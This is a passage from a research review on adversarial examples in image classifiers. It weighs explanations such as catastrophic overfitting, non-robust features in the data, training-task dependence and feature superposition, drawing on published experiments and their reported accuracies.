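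Other results from Zhao and colleagues make it doubtful that networks collapse because perturbations are easy to fit. Perturbations from a stable network formed separate clusters by class, while those from a collapsed network overlapped. Perturbations within a class were also more alike in PGD training than in FGSM training, even though it is FGSM training that tends to collapse. If easily classified perturbations caused the collapse, we would expect the opposite.

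Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that protect only against single-step attacks, and prevents it by perturbing the weights during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

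### Why a thorough attack closes the shortcut

The strongest objection to the conjecture is that the attack adapts to the network. For a linear network with labels $y=\pm1$ and score $\langle w, x\rangle$, the FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which moves the score away from the correct class for any nonzero $w$. A second classifier with weights $-w$ could predict the label correctly from every perturbation alone. But if the network switched to $-w$, its next perturbations would switch sign too. A linear network therefore can't use its own perturbations to predict the label, however easy they are for another classifier to fit.

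A nonlinear network can withstand a full FGSM step but fail against a smaller one in the same direction if its loss rises at the start of the step and falls again before the end. He et al. observed this in collapsed networks. As they enlarged an FGSM perturbation, the probability of the label used to compute the perturbation fell at first, then rose again as the perturbation approached the full limit. FGSM steps past the region where the loss is high, while an attack that takes small steps can stop inside it.

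The shortcut would be useless against an attack that always found the worst perturbation within the limit. The unperturbed image is also within the limit, so the loss on clean training images could never exceed the loss under attack. A network that did well on the perturbed images would therefore also do well on the clean ones.

PGD is an imperfect attack, and training with several steps can still collapse. With a limit of 16/255, He and colleagues also found collapses in multi-step training when each step was 12/255 or larger, and adding more steps did not help. Avoiding collapse depends on how thoroughly the attack searches within its limit. The usual steps are much smaller; Zhang and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 for adversarial training.

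PGD training even copes with easily fitted perturbations that do not adapt. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* added several kinds of poisoning noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and compared normal training with PGD training, both at 8/255. These are the accuracies on clean test images:

| Noise in the training images | Normal training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
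| None | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| DeepConfuse | 17.2% | 81.3% |
| NTGA | 11.2% | 83.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 22.7% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 8.6% | 77.4% |

A linear classifier can fit the first three kinds of noise almost perfectly, yet they hardly affect PGD training, probably because the training attack has the same size limit as the noise and can cancel it. Adversarial perturbations lower accuracy by about five points in PGD training, compared with 86 points in normal training. If PGD training can largely neutralize patterns that stay the same throughout training, patterns that reverse as soon as the network uses them are unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy.

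### Giving up useful features

Tsipras and colleagues offered a different explanation, that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops the network from using useful but non-robust features. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* uses the same Gaussian model as Tao and colleagues, with one robust feature and $d$ non-robust features of mean $\eta y$. If $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$, and the variance is 1, an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.02 can reverse the sign of the non-robust features' means, so the best robust linear classifier gives those features no weight.

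| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 92.1% | 49.4% |
| Best under attack | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The robust classifier is eight points less accurate here, although it has not fitted any perturbations. The perturbations do hamper learning in the sense that they make useful features misleading during training, so the classifier does not rely on those features.

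The paper also strengthened non-robust features in real images by changing each CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 to lower the loss for its correct label. It then ran PGD training with the same limit. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. In the Gaussian model, the change raises the mean of a non-robust feature to (η + ε)$y$. The training attack can subtract only ε, so η$y$ remains and the classifier keeps using the feature. A training limit of η + ε would cancel the mean entirely, and the paper proves that 2ε is enough for any data. On CIFAR-10, raising the training limit to 14/255 lowered clean accuracy to 80.0% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%. Clean and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions both times, consistent with the trade-off.

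Besides perturbations and robust features, a network under attack might fit noise in its training images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network whose perturbations are recomputed at every step. Each artificial image has one patch with a true signal and other patches with random noise. The attack nearly erases the signal, so the network learns it only partly, then memorizes the noise in each training image. It is then accurate on new clean images but not on new attacked ones. This result explains poor robustness on new images better than it explains lost clean accuracy. The analysis also cannot rule out the conjecture, because its model allows perturbations only along the true signal.

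Training the network on clean images first has produced mixed results. It might help if easy perturbations distracted the network from learning about the images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, delaying adversarial training by up to 40,000 steps changed final clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and raised clean accuracy from 69.6% to 71.3%, with about the same robustness. But clean accuracy without those clean epochs varies between 67.5% and 70.2% across their tables, so the gain may be partly chance.

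Applying the random-label test from He and colleagues to a network trained against PGD with small steps could separate the two explanations. A network that relied on perturbations would choose the random label more often than chance, while one that had only given up non-robust features would choose it less often.

Another test would use artificial data with no non-robust features. Adversarial training would then have no useful features to remove, but its perturbations would still depend on the label, so a loss of clean accuracy would favor the conjecture. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' control is close to this test when the added patterns are stronger than the perturbation limit, because the patterns alone are enough for robust classification. The network relied on them and did not collapse, even under FGSM training.

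## Whether non-robust features belong to the data, the training task or the network

The evidence for non-robust features so far comes from networks that learned to classify labeled images. Researchers have variously argued that these features are in the images for any learner to find, that they matter only to a network trained to classify, or that they result from how a network represents what it has learned.

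The gap in how easily perturbations and clean images are fit is weak evidence about whether non-robust features belong to the data, the training task or the network. The gradient formula implies that perturbations are easy to fit whenever the network's Jacobian changes little from image to image, regardless of what makes the network vulnerable. An account of non-robust features predicts something further about the gap only if it implies how similar the Jacobians are or what their common part contains.

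### Fragile patterns in medical images

If the patterns belong to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the relabeling experiment should also work on images very unlike cats and trucks. Mouton and colleagues ran it on their five medical datasets with an L∞ limit of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally regardless of its size. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue samples, a network trained only on the relabeled images scored 59.2% on clean images, where guessing would score 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, the score was 81.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

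Random targets let some robust features leak into the relabeled images, but this may not affect the PneumoniaMNIST result. Mouton and colleagues describe the whole altered dataset as looking mislabeled, so the target is presumably always a different class from the original. With only two classes, each image then has one possible target, so choosing targets at random is the same as using a fixed rule. A network that learned the visible signs of pneumonia from this dataset would therefore score below 50%.

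They also compared normal training with adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features. The corrupted test images had noise, blur, compression or similar changes.

| Dataset | Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST | Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
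| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

We would expect this if fragile patterns predict the label well in images like the training images but lead to wrong predictions in others. Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.

If the data account is right and networks trained on the same images learn overlapping patterns, a linear classifier fitted to one network's perturbations should also do fairly well on another's. The classifier should fail to transfer between two untrained networks, because their random directions have nothing in common. The gradient formula alone does not predict this difference.

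### Entanglement with robust features

Fragile patterns in a dataset could be accidents of how someone collected it, or small parts of things that people also recognize. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many are parts of things people recognize. For example, a network might recognize dogs partly by the texture of the nose, which is faint enough for a small perturbation to change but belongs to a larger pattern that people use.

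To test this, they took classifiers from the relabeling experiment, which should rely on non-robust features, and ran them on images in which only robust features should be useful. They made these images with the method Ilyas and colleagues used for their "robust" version of CIFAR-10, which constructs each image so that an adversarially trained network responds to it as it does to a real image. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than guessing on these images.

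| Targets in the relabeled images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust features only | ImageNet-9, clean | ImageNet-9, robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed permutation of the classes | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover four levels of robustness in the network that made the test images. On CIFAR-10, leakage could explain the random-target scores, since Goh got 23.5% accuracy on clean images using only leaked robust features. The fixed permutation rules out leakage, but its scores barely exceed guessing. The ImageNet-9 result is much stronger, at about twice the guessing rate.

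But the test assumes that the altered images contain no useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks learn non-robust features from training images made this way. The classifiers may therefore have recognized non-robust features left in the test images, without any entanglement.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for recognizable shapes in perturbations. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, they averaged 2,700 untargeted perturbations, computed on ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each of 270 networks. A single perturbation looks like static, but the averages showed the outline of the object with its brightness reversed. People shown only an averaged perturbation chose the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

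The averages were also more effective against other networks. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, they lowered the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 lowered it only to 63.3%, although ResNet-50 was one of the four.

Averaging perturbations over networks removes what is peculiar to each network and keeps what they share. The random directions from untrained networks would mostly cancel, so the outlines must come from training. However, the outlines seem weak in any single perturbation. VGG-16, an image classifier that was not among the 270 networks, recognized the class of 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network. Linear classifiers easily fit perturbations of this single-network kind on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 learned from photographs and might miss a real pattern in such unfamiliar inputs, but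 its low accuracy on them suggests that the easy fit uses something other than the outlines. Fitting a linear classifier to averaged perturbations would show how much of the gap remains without the peculiarities of single networks.

### Features that help with only one training task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that correlation with a label is too weak a standard for a useful feature. A meaningless mark stamped on every picture of one class would meet it. They require a feature to help under several training methods, including three that do not use labels:

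- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recolored copies of the same image.
- Masked image modeling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the training program has added to an image.

Li and colleagues made a "robust" version of each dataset by Ilyas and colleagues' method, and a "non-robust" version by matching the responses of a normally trained classifier instead. Each altered image takes the label of the image it was matched to. They trained networks on each version with all four methods, fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and tested it on clean images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images:

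$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the altered images}}{\text{accuracy after training on ordinary images}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the robust version scored at least 0.791 with all four methods, while the non-robust version scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust version scored 0.645 with supervised training but no more than about 0.14 with contrastive learning or a diffusion model. The robust version scored at least 0.77 with all three.

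Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that belong to a training task.

Their experiments show that the task influences which fragile patterns a network uses, but not that the patterns are missing from the data. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature's correlation with the label is a property of the images, so it stays the same even if a diffusion model does not use the feature. A score of 0.307 is also well above the roughly 0.1 expected from guessing.

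The three methods without labels may also discard the patterns before the linear classifier can use them. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore changes in color and framing, and a diffusion model is trained on images with noise much stronger than the patterns. Without labels, nothing in the training indicates that the faint part of an image matters more than the visible object. Testing the linear classifier on new altered images would check this. If it could not predict their new labels, the network must have discarded the patterns. If it could, but still failed on clean images, that would be much better evidence that the patterns are not useful.

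The gradient formula implies that the gap between how easily perturbations and clean images are fitted should depend on the training task. A contrastive loss uses no labels, so an attack that increases it cannot leak the label into the perturbations, which should then be harder to classify. If the attacker instead puts a classifier on top of the contrastively trained network and increases the cross-entropy loss, the perturbations leak the label again. If non-robust features belong to the training task, a linear classifier fitted to perturbations from a supervised network should also do badly on perturbations from a contrastively trained network, even with the same images and architecture.

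### Interference between features inside the network

The third account blames superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. "Feature" has a different meaning here: it is a concept that the network represents as a direction $v_i$ in the space of a hidden layer's values. With more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular. When features are active with strengths $a_i$, reading out feature $j$ gives

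$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \langle v_j, v_i\rangle.$$

Interference between features stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. Suppose a layer spreads 401 features evenly over 80 dimensions, so that any two have a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total L2 length of ε can shift the readout of one feature by up to about 2.2ε. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the limit would be ε.

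Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Making features active less often leads the network to represent more of them. Its vulnerability generally rose with the number of features represented, but dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

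Gorton and Lewis could not control or directly measure superposition in a real network. For ResNet-18, they instead measured the error of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The error was lower for adversarially trained networks, and they infer that these networks have less superposition. But the error may also be lower because a network that discards fine detail has less to describe, so the result does not show that interference caused the original vulnerability.

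Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task with an exact right answer. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They proved that the best attack from class $s$ toward class $t$ is

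$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions of the two classes there. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any perturbation size they tested.

For example, suppose seven classes have one input each, and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. An attack toward a neighboring class raises that class's input by 0.38 units, but raises an unrelated class's input by 0.85. About 89% of the perturbation's squared length is in inputs that are evidence for neither the original class nor the target.

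They also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. They compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the last layer's geometry. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional setup itself accounts for part of the high correlation, because all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers and have to change together. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

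The more superposition compresses the classes, the harder untargeted perturbations should be to fit, which bears on the gap that the gradient formula leaves open. In the example of seven classes on a circle, either neighbor of a class can be the runner-up, so each class has two possible untargeted perturbations, both keeping the original label. If we draw all of them as points on a circle, the line joining one class's pair crosses the line joining the next class's. A linear classifier gives each class a convex region, so it can't classify all these points correctly. It could if the seven classes had perpendicular directions. Compression is unlikely to explain the 91.5% that Yu and colleagues found for ResNet-18, whose last hidden layer has 512 dimensions for ten classes. The transformers with narrow layers would be a good place to test its effect.

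### An attempt to join superposition to non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabeling experiment succeeds because attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. The seven-class example is consistent with this explanation, since part of the perturbation is real evidence for the target class and a second network could learn from that part.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes a closer link, in which adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so that it has fewer to represent. Elimadi used the same toy network and multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to serve as robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to serve as non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while a normally trained network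 dropped no features at two of those levels.

The result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attack could perturb each input by up to 10% of the average input length. By a rough calculation, that is at least five times the size of an active weak feature, enough to erase or fake any of them. The weak features also don't predict a class label, because the network is trained only to reproduce its input. The experiment shows that both accounts can describe the same network, but not that both describe an image classifier.

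### The size of the region assigned to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability was high enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

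$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space. It was about 3,060 for a normally trained network and about 10 for real images of a class. A region that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image, so a short step from a dog can reach "cat". Among 18 networks, those that better withstood attacks had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250.

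The method itself partly produces the correlation with robustness. Uniform random noise already has a ratio of 3,072. If a network is fragile, a slight change to the noise is enough to reach the region, so the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise. The ratio then measures the fragility itself rather than its cause.

Salvatore and colleagues' results for CLIP, a network trained by contrastive learning to match images with descriptions, also bear on the task account. On images of CIFAR-10's size, CLIP had ratios of about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". On larger images, a meaningless string of letters gave about as high a ratio as real descriptions. Training without class labels may change which perturbations work, but it does not seem to remove the problem.

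This account makes no prediction about the gap, because a large region implies that each image has a short perturbation, but not that the perturbations of different images share a direction.

### Clean images on which fragile patterns mislead

Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 clean images of ImageNet's validation set. There were 5,002 images (10.0%) that only the normal network classified correctly, and 2,140 (4.3%) that only the robust network did. They call these 2,140 images jammed, and argue that fragile patterns in them mislead the normal network.

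With fine detail removed, the normal network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. That figure needs a control because the network originally got all of these images wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at zero and any change to the images can only raise it. Two normally trained networks would also each get some images right that the other gets wrong, and comparing them would show how much of the effect is ordinary disagreement.

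Which images are jammed depends heavily on the network. Two architectures typically shared less than 15% of the images jammed for either one. After cropping 2% from the edges, 738 images were no longer jammed and 873 others became jammed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute jamming to the combination of network and data rather than to particular bad images.

This does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because a useful feature only has to correlate with the label on average, and the normal network gained more images than it lost. But the results suggest that natural fragile patterns differ from whatever makes perturbations easy to fit. When the researchers moved the fine detail of a jammed image onto another image, the network gave the new image the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail had its effect only together with the image it came from, whereas a linear classifier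 needs a pattern that indicates the same label in every image.

### Where the accounts conflict

These explanations are largely compatible. The images determine which patterns predict the label, the training task influences which of these a network learns, and the number of dimensions limits how separately the network can represent them. The data can also affect how these representations interfere. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred between separately trained networks only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, but 98% of the time when correlations among the inputs forced the networks into similar arrangements. Shared data could therefore explain why attacks transfer, even if interference makes the attacks possible. Crawford and colleagues found that some adversarial examples use shared features and others exploit one network's bugs, which also leaves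 room for causes in both the data and the network.

Researchers disagree about whether fragility belongs to a pattern or to the way a network represents it. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it interferes with. Two artificial tasks suggest that either the pattern or its representation can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. In the task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier that averages thousands of weak inputs is vulnerable even though it has no hidden layer in which features could interfere. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is genuine evidence for its class, and the network is vulnerable only when its hidden layer is too narrow.

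The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not distinguish between these cases. The narrow network's class score correlates with the label, so it also counts as a useful, non-robust feature if an attack can reverse that correlation. Distinguishing them in real images would require a network with enough dimensions to represent its features without interference. If that network were just as easy to fool, the result would support the view that non-robust features belong to the data. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes and is easy to fool, which counts against interference between classes as the main cause there. But nobody knows how many other features it represents in those dimensions, so interference among them remains possible.
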